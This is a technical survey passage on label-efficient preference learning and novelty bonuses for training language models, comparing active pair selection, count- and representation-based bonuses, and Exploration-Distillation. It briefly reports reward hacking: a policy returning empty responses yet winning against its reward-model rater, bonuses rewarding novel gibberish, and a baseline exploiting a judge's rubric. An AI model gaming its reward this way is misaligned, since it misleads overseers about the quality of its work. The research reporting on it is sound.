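| Periodic | Policy retrained every 25,600 labels | No | Random |
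| Online | Policy updated every 64 labels | Yes | Random two of 16 |
| Information-directed | Policy updated every 64 labels | Yes | Highest variance among 16 |

The last two rows isolate the effect of exploration, since both algorithms use online updating and the nudge. Information-directed exploration reached higher win rates than online training with random pairs. It also has a more complex main head, but such a head didn't improve the other algorithms, so choosing which pairs to label helped.

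Offline and online training also differ in several other ways. Asghari and colleagues report that online updating and exploration each gave very large gains, but they state a label saving only for the complete method. The tenfold saving is therefore the combined effect, and exploration alone must account for less. Results from the periodic algorithm don't show how much each change contributes at 20,000 labels, because its first 25,600 labels are all on the starting model's responses.

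Adding a small positive constant ε, called the affirmative nudge, to each training signal stops online training from collapsing. For example, if the reward model gives response Y a 70% chance of beating Y′, the signals are 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 for Y and −0.2 for Y′. With an ε of 0.05, they become 0.25 and −0.15. Lowering the learning rate only delayed the collapse, and returning to an earlier version of the policy avoided it, but both gave worse results than the nudge.

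Asghari and colleagues don't explain why the nudge works. If responses came from the policy's full distribution, a constant would cancel out on average, because the probabilities add up to one. But their candidates use only the five most probable tokens at each step, so for randomly sampled responses ε shifts probability towards those five tokens and away from the rest of the vocabulary. This shift may keep the policy from drifting into text it has never tested. It is also close to the opposite of an exploration bonus, since it favours what the policy already writes.

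The online algorithms have another advantage over offline training. After each batch, they also train the policy on the responses that the reward model scores highest and lowest among the 16, while the offline algorithm uses only random pairs. This requires no extra labels, so an offline learner could do it too. Some of the saving in labels may come from better use of the reward model rather than better labels.

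### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues also project that their method would need only a million labels to match offline training on a billion, a thousandfold saving. This is an extrapolation. They fitted the curve

win rate = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b)

to each method's results, where n is the number of labels and a and b are constants. They then extended both curves and read off how many labels each method would need for the same win rate. Their training set had 200,000 prompts with one label each, so the offline curve extends 5,000 times beyond the data.

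Small errors in b have a large effect when extrapolating that far. For the saving to grow from tenfold at 20,000 labels to a thousandfold at a million, b must be about 2.2 times as large for the complete method as for offline training. If the true ratio were 1.8, the saving at a million labels would be about 230-fold.

The formula also assumes that both win rates keep rising towards 100%. In the experiments by Dwaracherla and colleagues, every method's win rate levelled off, which they attributed to the reward model's limited capacity. The tenfold saving was measured in simulation, but the thousandfold saving depends on trends that nobody has observed at that scale.

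### Savings in other studies

Reported savings from earlier active-query methods were smaller, and Asghari and colleagues put them at two- to fivefold. Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, matched DPO with about half as many labels. They also prove that the number of queries a related algorithm needs grows at most as d²/Δ², up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features and Δ is the gap between the best response and the others. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) argues that many other methods have only worst-case guarantees, and proposes one whose label requirement adapts to the problem's difficulty.

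*Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that needed 33% to 68% fewer labels on two datasets of human preferences. The method selects uncertain comparisons and spreads them over varied prompts, because a learner might otherwise use many labels on near-copies of the same question.

Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, chose pairs for DPO in almost the opposite way. Their main rule prioritises pairs with a large gap between the two implicit rewards, where the policy seems confident. If the policy is confidently wrong, the label produces a large correction. With models of about 800 million parameters and GPT-4 as the rater, this raised win rates by 1 to 6 percentage points on average. On film reviews, the win rate was 82% with 256 labels, compared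 with 76% for random pairs, but the lead fell to 2 points with 768 labels. These results are averages over nine runs, so they are more reliable than most results for bonuses.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) say in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* that *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* (2023) uses upper confidence bounds. They object that this method and several others choose among responses from a fixed model, which may never produce good ones. Their agent, SEA, combines Thompson sampling with continual updates to the policy. On a summarisation task, it needed fewer labels than XPO or the method of Muldrew and colleagues. This is one of the few direct tests of choosing which pairs to label against adding an exploration bonus, but it doesn't isolate the effect of choosing pairs, because SEA also changes how the policy searches for responses and learns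 from preferences.

Liu and colleagues also point out that the best comparison to request depends on who labels it. A paid rater can compare two bad responses if the answer is informative. A chatbot user choosing between two replies wants both to be good, so the system has to limit regret while it learns.

### When random pairs do as well or better

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee et al., 2026) tested a version of Muldrew and colleagues' rule on newer models with up to 7 billion parameters. The rule first selects prompts with high policy entropy, then pairs with a large gap in implicit reward. It gave no consistent gain over random pairs in online DPO. With GPT-5-mini as the rater on prompts about harmful behaviour, random pairs did better on all three models, with win rates of 85.5%, 85.1% and 68.5%, against 78.5%, 66.4% and 65.1% for the rule.

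The rule also made each cycle of querying and training about 20 times slower. That is a serious drawback when a program supplies the labels, though it might be acceptable if each label took an expert ten minutes. Oh and colleagues suggest that modern policies already produce pairs so informative that selecting among them adds little. But they tested only one rule, and it doesn't measure disagreement between reward models, so their result doesn't contradict that of Asghari and colleagues.

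Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) present a more direct challenge in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. They used an epistemic neural network to choose pairs of responses from 30 language models, and a large language model to label the pairs. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO on each resulting dataset and, separately, a new reward model. The table shows the gain over the starting model in percentage points, averaged over four benchmarks for DPO and measured on RewardBench 2 for the reward model.

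| Rule for choosing pairs | Gain with DPO | Gain for the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Infomax | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 12.0 | 33.9 |

Infomax and double Thompson sampling, the rules behind the two Google DeepMind results, were worse than random choice for DPO. The last two rules are designed to select pairs with a large difference in quality. Double reversed Thompson sampling pairs the best response according to one random draw from the reward model with the worst according to another. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the highest optimistic win rate. With 5,000 to 10,000 labels, both gave better DPO results than random pairs did with 60,000.

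Melikidze and colleagues explain that double Thompson sampling often compares two strong responses, which gives DPO little contrast to learn from. The label may be very informative about which response is better, but DPO also trains on that pair and lowers the probability of a good response. The DeepMind algorithm avoids this conflict because its labels train a reward model, which can score other pairs for the policy, including the best and worst of 16 responses. A selection rule that works with a separate reward model may therefore fail with DPO.

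### Rare responses and real raters

Choosing among samples can't reveal a response that the policy never samples. If a good response has a probability of one in a thousand, it will be among 16 candidates for about 1.6% of prompts and in a random pair for about 0.2%, so even a perfect selection rule can label it at most eight times as often as random pairing would. The restriction to the five most probable tokens limits selection further, because a response that needs the sixth most probable token at any step can't become a candidate until training changes the ranking. Selection saves labels when informative responses are already among the samples, but it doesn't solve the problem that XPO was designed for.

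In both DeepMind experiments, the simulated rater that supplied the labels also judged the final responses, so the win rates may not reflect what people want. Oh and colleagues report an extreme case in which a 2-billion-parameter policy learned, in one run, to return empty responses and still had a win rate above 70% according to the reward model used as the rater.

Simulated raters are often more consistent than people too. Muldrew and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave the same label more than 90% of the time when asked twice, well above the usual agreement between human annotators. Dwaracherla and colleagues made their simulated rater noisier, so that it repeated its label only about 62% of the time. But its noise followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, whereas people get tired, misread long answers and favour a confident tone. If the pairs on which the heads' predictions differ most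 are also the hardest for people to judge, selecting those pairs will produce worse labels than random choice and lose some of its advantage.

Human labels also take time. With 64 labels per update, 20,000 labels require about 312 updates, and each has to wait for the previous labels. At one update a day, that would take more than ten months. Larger batches would be faster, but the choice of comparisons would then rely on older information.

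Other groups can't yet check the DeepMind result directly. Asghari and colleagues say they did not intend to give enough detail to reproduce it. Their prompts come from an internal collection, and they don't publish the size of the nudge or other important settings. Testing the result independently would require running the same online algorithm with both random and selected pairs, repeating the runs, and using human raters for at least the final comparison.

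## Novelty bonuses when answers can be checked

When a program can check a language model's answers, it can score an unusual attempt immediately, without relying on a reward model's estimate. Since 2025, several groups have added novelty bonuses to this kind of training, mostly on mathematics. Most report that the trained model solves more problems, especially when it gets many attempts. One group also tested general knowledge and found that the bonus lowered performance somewhat. The group got better results by giving the bonus to a separate model that is never deployed to users.

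### What a checker restores

The proofs for small decision problems rely on true rewards, a chance to recover from mistakes, a bonus that shrinks with experience, and states that recur or resemble one another. A checker supplies a nearly true reward, though it still passes a faulty argument that happens to end in the right number.

UCB1 needs its bonus because a slot machine's average payout is noisy. A checker is more reliable than the proofs require, since it gives the same verdict on the same answer every time. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) point out in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* that a learner should therefore abandon a wrong answer after one try, provided that training on one question doesn't affect the others. A bonus of 1/√N would still be 0.1 for that answer after 100 tries. With a checker, the main use of a bonus is to keep the policy's attempts varied.

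Checkable answers don't restore the other conditions. Whole responses still never recur, so most bonuses need a measure of similarity. A bonus shrinks only if it keeps a record of earlier attempts, and not all bonuses do. Recovery is also harder than it looks because, although the model can always start a new response, each update changes weights that it uses for every other question.

Song and colleagues measured this side effect by tracking everything that GRPO sampled during training. GRPO learns nothing directly from a question when every sampled answer is wrong. If training on some questions didn't affect the others, the model in training should solve at least as many questions as the base model does with the same number of samples. It solved questions faster at first but solved fewer than the base model in the end. It also gave fewer distinct answers than the base model on questions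 it had never solved. The loss of variety had spread from the solved questions to the unsolved ones, where the model still needed varied answers.

### Rare final answers

Long solutions don't recur, but final answers do. Even in large samples from the base models, Song and colleagues found fewer than 50 different answers per question on average, so a program can simply count them. Their bonus for answer a to question x is

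min{1, 1/√N(x, a)},

where N is the number of times training has produced that answer. The update ignores the tokens of the answer itself. Otherwise the model could collect the bonus by keeping its reasoning and writing a different number at the end.

Their main experiments trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 questions from the MATH dataset and Qwen2.5-7B on 3,840 harder questions, with three runs each. The bonus helped both models solve more of the training questions, but only the Llama model improved clearly on test problems. Song and colleagues suspect that returning to answers already marked wrong hurts generalisation.

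They therefore subtract a constant from the bonus. If the constant is 0.5, an answer that has come up once gets +0.5, one that has come up four times gets 0, and one that has come up 100 times gets −0.4. When every answer in a group is correct, they set the bonus to 0, because the model would otherwise learn to avoid a correct answer once it became common.

Another version, meant to make the finished model's answers more varied, penalises answers that repeat within the current batch and ignores earlier batches. Averaged over MATH-500, AMC 2023 and two years of AIME, both versions beat GRPO at almost every number of attempts from 1 to 32. The exception was the count-based version on Qwen early in training, which had a lower pass@1 than GRPO but a much higher pass@32.

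Counting final answers can't distinguish between two methods that reach the same result, or between a lucky guess and a derivation. It also requires a short answer, which a computer program or a written proof doesn't have.

### Unusual hidden states

*Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls, Foster and colleagues, 2025) compares whole responses instead. Its method, RepExp, averages the model's last-layer hidden states over all the tokens of a response and compresses the result to 512 numbers. It then applies the elliptical bonus from linear bandits, without the square root. Averaging over all tokens was more than twice as sample-efficient as using only the last token's hidden state.

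The first test of the bonus used no training. A fixed model wrote a large pool of candidate responses, and RepExp repeatedly picked the one least like those already picked and sent it to the checker. With Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, this raised the efficiency of checking by more than 50% on two mathematics benchmarks, a programming benchmark and an arithmetic puzzle. The method saves no computation, because the model still has to write all the candidates, but it would help where each check takes an expert's time.

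During training, Tuyls and colleagues add a multiple of the bonus to each response's reward and compute the matrix Σ from the responses in the same GRPO group. Suppose three of four responses have features (1, 0), the fourth has (0, 1), and λ = 1. Then Σ is diagonal with entries 4 and 2, so the three similar responses each get a bonus of 0.25 and the fourth gets 0.5. Because Σ includes no responses from earlier groups, the bonus rewards variety within a group but does not fade over training. The same four responses would get the same bonuses a thousand steps later.

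After this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did as well on AIME 2024 with 80 attempts per problem as a GRPO-trained copy did with 256. Across the three benchmarks tested, the bonus reduced the number of attempts needed by a factor of 3.2 to 13.4. Ordinary training often leaves a model worse than its base model when both are given many attempts, and the bonus prevented this. On AIME, it did slightly worse than another method, Unlikeliness, up to 64 attempts and better beyond that.

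### Prediction error, surprise and embeddings

Random network distillation also works on hidden states. Punjwani and Goldblum take hidden states from three intermediate layers, average them over the response, and use the mean prediction error across the layers as the bonus. Unlike the RepExp bonus, this bonus depends on earlier groups, because the predictors keep learning throughout the run. *Navigate the Unknown* (2025) also computes an exploration reward for a whole reasoning trace, and allocates it based on errors.

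*CDE* (2025) bases a bonus on perplexity, which measures how improbable a response is under the model that wrote it. If the tokens have a typical probability of 80%, the perplexity is 1.25, and at 50% it is 2. Perplexity takes almost no extra compute, but like an entropy term it depends only on the policy's current probabilities and does not reflect what has already failed. *CDE* also derives a bonus from disagreement between the heads of a multi-head critic. This is closer to epistemic uncertainty, but it requires a critic, which GRPO lacks.

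*ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate small network to turn each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The bonus is 1 minus the highest cosine similarity between the new response and any other response to the same prompt, whether from an earlier step or from the same group. A near-copy of an earlier response gets almost no bonus, however long ago the model wrote the original.

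| Method | What counts as unfamiliar | Compared with | Which responses can earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | A rare final answer | All earlier answers to the question | All, except in all-correct groups |
| RepExp | An unusual hidden state | The same group | All |
| Punjwani and Goldblum | High prediction error | Everything the predictor has trained on | Correct ones |
| *CDE*, perplexity version | An improbable response | Nothing | Limited by the size of the task reward |
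| *ExTra* | An embedding far from all others | Earlier and current responses to the prompt | Correct ones |

### Paying only for correct answers

Punjwani and Goldblum found that giving the bonus to every response made training unstable, because the model could raise its reward by writing novel garbage. They therefore give it only to correct responses, as do Hu and colleagues.

In one example, two of the four responses in a group are correct, one is wrong in a familiar way, and one is gibberish. The bonus has a weight of 1, and the advantage is calculated as in GRPO.

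| Response | Task reward | Novelty | Advantage if all earn the bonus | Advantage if only correct ones do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, familiar | 1 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.75 |
| Correct, unusual | 1 | 0.4 | 0.68 | 1.22 |
| Wrong, familiar | 0 | 0.1 | −1.67 | −0.99 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 1.5 | 0.86 | −0.99 |

Without the restriction, training reinforces the gibberish most strongly. With it, the unusual correct solution gains the most and both wrong responses lose.

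*CDE* instead caps the bonus at |r|/κ, where r is the task reward and κ is a constant. If wrong answers earn 0, their cap is also 0, which has the same effect as the restriction. If they earn −1 and κ is 2, the bonus can raise their reward to at most −0.5, well below that of a correct answer.

Limiting the bonus to correct answers has a serious drawback. Classic bonuses were meant to lead an agent to a reward it had never found, but here the model receives no bonus on a problem until it has solved it. The bonus can help with an unsolved problem only indirectly, if learning to vary its solutions to other problems also leads the model to vary its attempts at this one.

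Hu and colleagues add a second mechanism for problems on which every response in the group fails. It selects a partial solution from the failed responses that the model wrote with low average entropy, on the theory that confident steps are more often sound. A later batch continues from that point, as in Go-Explore. The entropy of a partial solution had a correlation of only −0.23 with its chance of leading to a correct answer, but the 20 alternatives they tried all correlated more weakly.

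They trained Qwen3-1.7B for 250 steps and averaged the results over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 47.1% | 66.4% |
| Restarting from partial solutions only | 48.0% | 65.2% |
| Novelty bonus only | 51.1% | 70.6% |
| Both | 52.0% | 73.2% |

Restarting lowered pass@16 when used alone but raised it when combined with the bonus. Hu and colleagues explain that without the bonus, the method keeps restarting from similar partial solutions. The largest gain in pass@16 was 20 points on AIME 2024, or six of the 30 problems. With a different model, Nemotron-1.5B, the combined method gained only 1.0 point in pass@1 and 2.6 in pass@16.

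### Adding the bonus after normalisation

If the bonus is already part of the reward, GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation can enlarge it enormously.

Suppose all four responses in a group are correct. Three are familiar and earn a bonus of 0.01, while the fourth is slightly unusual and earns 0.05. The rewards are 1.01, 1.01, 1.01 and 1.05, with a mean of 1.02 and a standard deviation of 0.017. The unusual response gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58. GRPO would give the same advantages to one correct answer and three wrong ones. A smaller weight on the bonus wouldn't help, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight.

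Hu and colleagues normalise the task rewards before adding the bonus. All four task rewards are equal, so their advantages are zero, and the final values are 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.05. The unusual solution is still reinforced the most, but only weakly, and the familiar solutions no longer get negative advantages. The weight on the bonus again directly sets how much advantage a completely novel correct response can gain. *Navigate the Unknown* adds its exploration reward after computing advantages for a similar reason, and Song and colleagues also keep their bonus outside the normalised term.

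Punjwani and Goldblum add their novelty bonus to the reward itself. They train with DAPO, whose dynamic sampling replaces groups whose responses are all right or all wrong, so the extreme case above can't arise. In mixed groups, the bonus still changes the mean and standard deviation of the rewards, and therefore the advantage of every response.

### Giving the bonus to a separate model

Restricting the bonus to correct answers doesn't protect knowledge or skills that the checker doesn't test. Punjwani and Goldblum point out that a model could forget most of Wikipedia and still earn a high reward on mathematics. They tested this risk on Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B and the 3-billion-parameter Ministral 3.

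Adding an RND bonus with a weight of 0.5 directly to DAPO made the models' output more varied. On AIME 2024, the number of distinct final answers per problem rose from 8.5 to 9.4 for the smallest model, and the share of distinct four-word sequences rose from 0.31 to 0.34. But average accuracy on mathematics fell slightly for all three models, and so did pass@64, so the extra answers were evidently mostly wrong. In another test with weights from 0.25 to 2 and three random seeds, the bonus again lowered mathematics scores compared with DAPO alone.

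The models trained with the bonus also scored lower than they had before training on tests of general knowledge, logical puzzles and following instructions. Punjwani and Goldblum call these losses modest but suspect that longer training would make them larger.

Their alternative, Exploration-Distillation, keeps the bonus away from the final model. One round works as follows.

1. Copy the starting model and train the copy, called the explorer, for 200 steps with the novelty bonus.
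2. Keep only the explorer's solutions that have the correct answer, finish within the length limit and contain no repetitive loops. For each problem, keep the shortest of these, up to 500 in total.
3. Fine-tune the original model on these solutions to produce the student.
4. Train the student for 100 steps with the correctness reward alone.

The full version divides the same 300 steps among several explorers and rounds. Each round starts from the previous round's student and uses new problems, and the bonus weight falls from 0.75 to 0.25 over four rounds. The table gives pass@1, then pass@64, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks.

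| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Ministral 3, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 43.4%, 73.8% | 61.1%, 79.9% | 28.0%, 56.5% |
| DAPO | 45.6%, 74.6% | 62.6%, 81.1% | 29.6%, 60.1% |
| DAPO with novelty bonus | 45.1%, 74.4% | 62.2%, 80.8% | 29.2%, 59.2% |
| DAPO, four times as many steps | 47.3%, 76.2% | 63.6%, 82.8% | 30.9%, 62.4% |
| Exploration-Distillation, one round | 48.9%, 77.8% | 64.7%, 84.5% | 32.2%, 64.6% |
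| Exploration-Distillation, full version | 51.8%, 83.0% | 66.5%, 87.6% | 34.8%, 72.6% |

One round beat DAPO even when DAPO had four times as many steps. The full version scored 6 to 12 points higher than ordinary DAPO at 64 attempts, and the student did not lose general ability. Fine-tuning on the filtered solutions adds a small amount of training to the 300 steps, with at most 500 solutions per round, each used twice.

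The student's solutions also differed more in substance. A classifier that groups solutions by approach found about 50% more distinct approaches per sample from the full version than from DAPO. The explorers' variety had a drawback, as their written reasoning tended to give less support to their final answers.

On AIME 2024, Qwen3-1.7B scored 50.1% with DAPO and 52.8% with one full round. Removing either the filter or the final reinforcement learning stage lowered the score to 49.8%. With three explorers, keeping every correct solution gave an average of 48.95% over the five benchmarks, no better than a single explorer, while the full filter raised it to 49.47%. The filter therefore does more than remove wrong answers.

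Raising the weight on the explorer's bonus helped only up to a point. As the weight rose from 0.25 to 2, the explorer's distinct answers per AIME problem doubled from 11.6 to 23.6. The student's distinct answers rose from 9.6 to 10.0 at a weight of 0.75, then fell to 7.9 at a weight of 2, below the 8.5 of ordinary DAPO. The explorer's pass@k had fallen at that weight, so it presumably solved fewer of the problems the student could learn from.

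### How much of the gain comes from novelty

Exploration-Distillation changes more than where the bonus is applied. The student learns from short, correct solutions before its own reinforcement learning, a step that DeepSeek-R1's developers used without any novelty bonus. The student's reinforcement learning also uses one-fifth of the DAPO baseline's learning rate. Punjwani and Goldblum list no bonus weight below 0.25 for the explorer. Running the same procedure with a weight of zero would show how much the bonus contributes.

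Their comparison of bonuses gives a partial answer. With Qwen3-1.7B and one round, the average score was 48.9% with RND, 48.1% with an elliptical bonus adapted from RepExp and 47.4% with a bonus for distance from recent correct solutions. DAPO scored 45.6%, so even the weakest bonus achieved more than half of RND's gain over it. Either all three bonuses help the model find useful solutions, or much of the gain comes from filtering and fine-tuning.

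The finding that a direct bonus hurts also seems to conflict with *ExTra*, which started from the same Qwen3-1.7B model, gave its bonus only to correct answers and gained 4 points. However, *ExTra* measured that gain against GRPO, a baseline that scored 2.2 points below DAPO on AIME 2024 in Punjwani and Goldblum's tests. The set-ups differ in other ways too. The *ExTra* model with only the novelty bonus scored 31.7% on AIME 2024, far below the 47.8% that plain GRPO reached in Punjwani and Goldblum's tests. A bonus may have more to add when the baseline is weaker. *ExTra* also applied its bonus after normalisation and kept a longer memory of earlier solutions, both of which could have helped.

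Neither result settles whether direct bonuses are safe. Tuyls, Song, Hu and their colleagues report gains on reasoning benchmarks, which would not have revealed a loss of general knowledge. Takashiro and colleagues accept that exploration bonuses can be effective but object that their weight against the task reward needs careful tuning. That tuning becomes harder if the damage appears only on tests that nobody runs during training.

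Exploration-Distillation has been tried only on mathematics, with models of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters and about 1,200 training problems. The gains stopped growing beyond three explorers and four rounds, though Punjwani and Goldblum expect a larger budget to support more of both. They also expect the method to help more on long tasks and theorem proving, where correct solutions are rarer, but have not tested it there.

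### Bonuses for tasks without a checker

Some methods keep the bonus and replace the checker with the model's own judgement. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) rewards a mathematical answer when the intermediate steps consistently point towards it, and adds a curiosity reward for improbable steps to keep the answers varied enough to compare. Llama-3.2-3B trained this way, without known solutions, scored 51.2% on MATH-500, compared with 51.8% for GRPO with checked answers. Because the task was mathematics, the trained model could still be tested against known answers, which isn't possible with fiction.

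In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to write short stories. For each prompt, the model wrote eight stories, and a frozen copy of the starting model compared every pair on criteria such as plot or dialogue. A story's reward was the share of comparisons it won. Training started with one criterion and added another every 100 steps, so that the model had less time to learn the judge's weaknesses on any one criterion. Three professional annotators preferred the trained model's stories to the starting model's 70.5% of the time.

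That result is for the method without a novelty bonus. In a separate test, Motwani and colleagues added the RepExp bonus with a weight of 0.1. They also tried combining it with a "usefulness" bonus, which rewards a story if showing it to the model makes the other stories easier to predict. The win rates are against the starting model.

| Method | FictionBench, win rate | Creative Writing v3, win rate | LechMazur, score out of 100 |
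|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 73.9% | 69.3% | 80.9 |
| Novelty bonus | 60.0% | 48.9% | 82.2 |
| Novelty and usefulness bonuses | 66.0% | 51.1% | 82.3 |

The novelty bonus raised the LechMazur score by 1.3 points but lowered the win rate by 14 points on one benchmark and 20 on the other. These results give little support to Motwani and colleagues' claim that the bonuses sometimes offer strong gains, especially when combined.

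These differences are noisy. FictionBench compares only 40 pairs of stories and asks the judge about each pair seven times, so a win rate of 60% has a standard error of about 8 points. Changing only the order of the criteria moved the Creative Writing win rate between 51% and 72%. The win rate with the novelty bonus falls just below that range, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the bonus is harmful.

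The size of the bonus may be part of the reason. Motwani and colleagues standardise it within each group, so after weighting it always has a standard deviation of 0.1. If the judge ranks eight stories consistently, their win rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.33. The bonus is almost a third as large as this main signal, and it stays that large even when the stories barely differ. There is also no correctness test to limit the bonus, so a story can receive it for being strange.

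It is unknown whether the bonus led the model to exploit the judge's errors. Motwani and colleagues found such exploitation in a baseline that scored stories against a fixed rubric. Its training reward rose almost to the maximum, but its win rate on FictionBench did not consistently improve. Its stories also became more repetitive, and some contained stray symbols. They describe no similar analysis for the runs with a novelty bonus, and their human annotators did not judge those runs.

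A separate explorer would be harder to use for stories than for mathematics. Exploration-Distillation protects the student by passing on only correct solutions, but another judge would have to filter the stories. If that judge made the same errors that the explorer had learned to exploit, stories exploiting those errors would reach the student.
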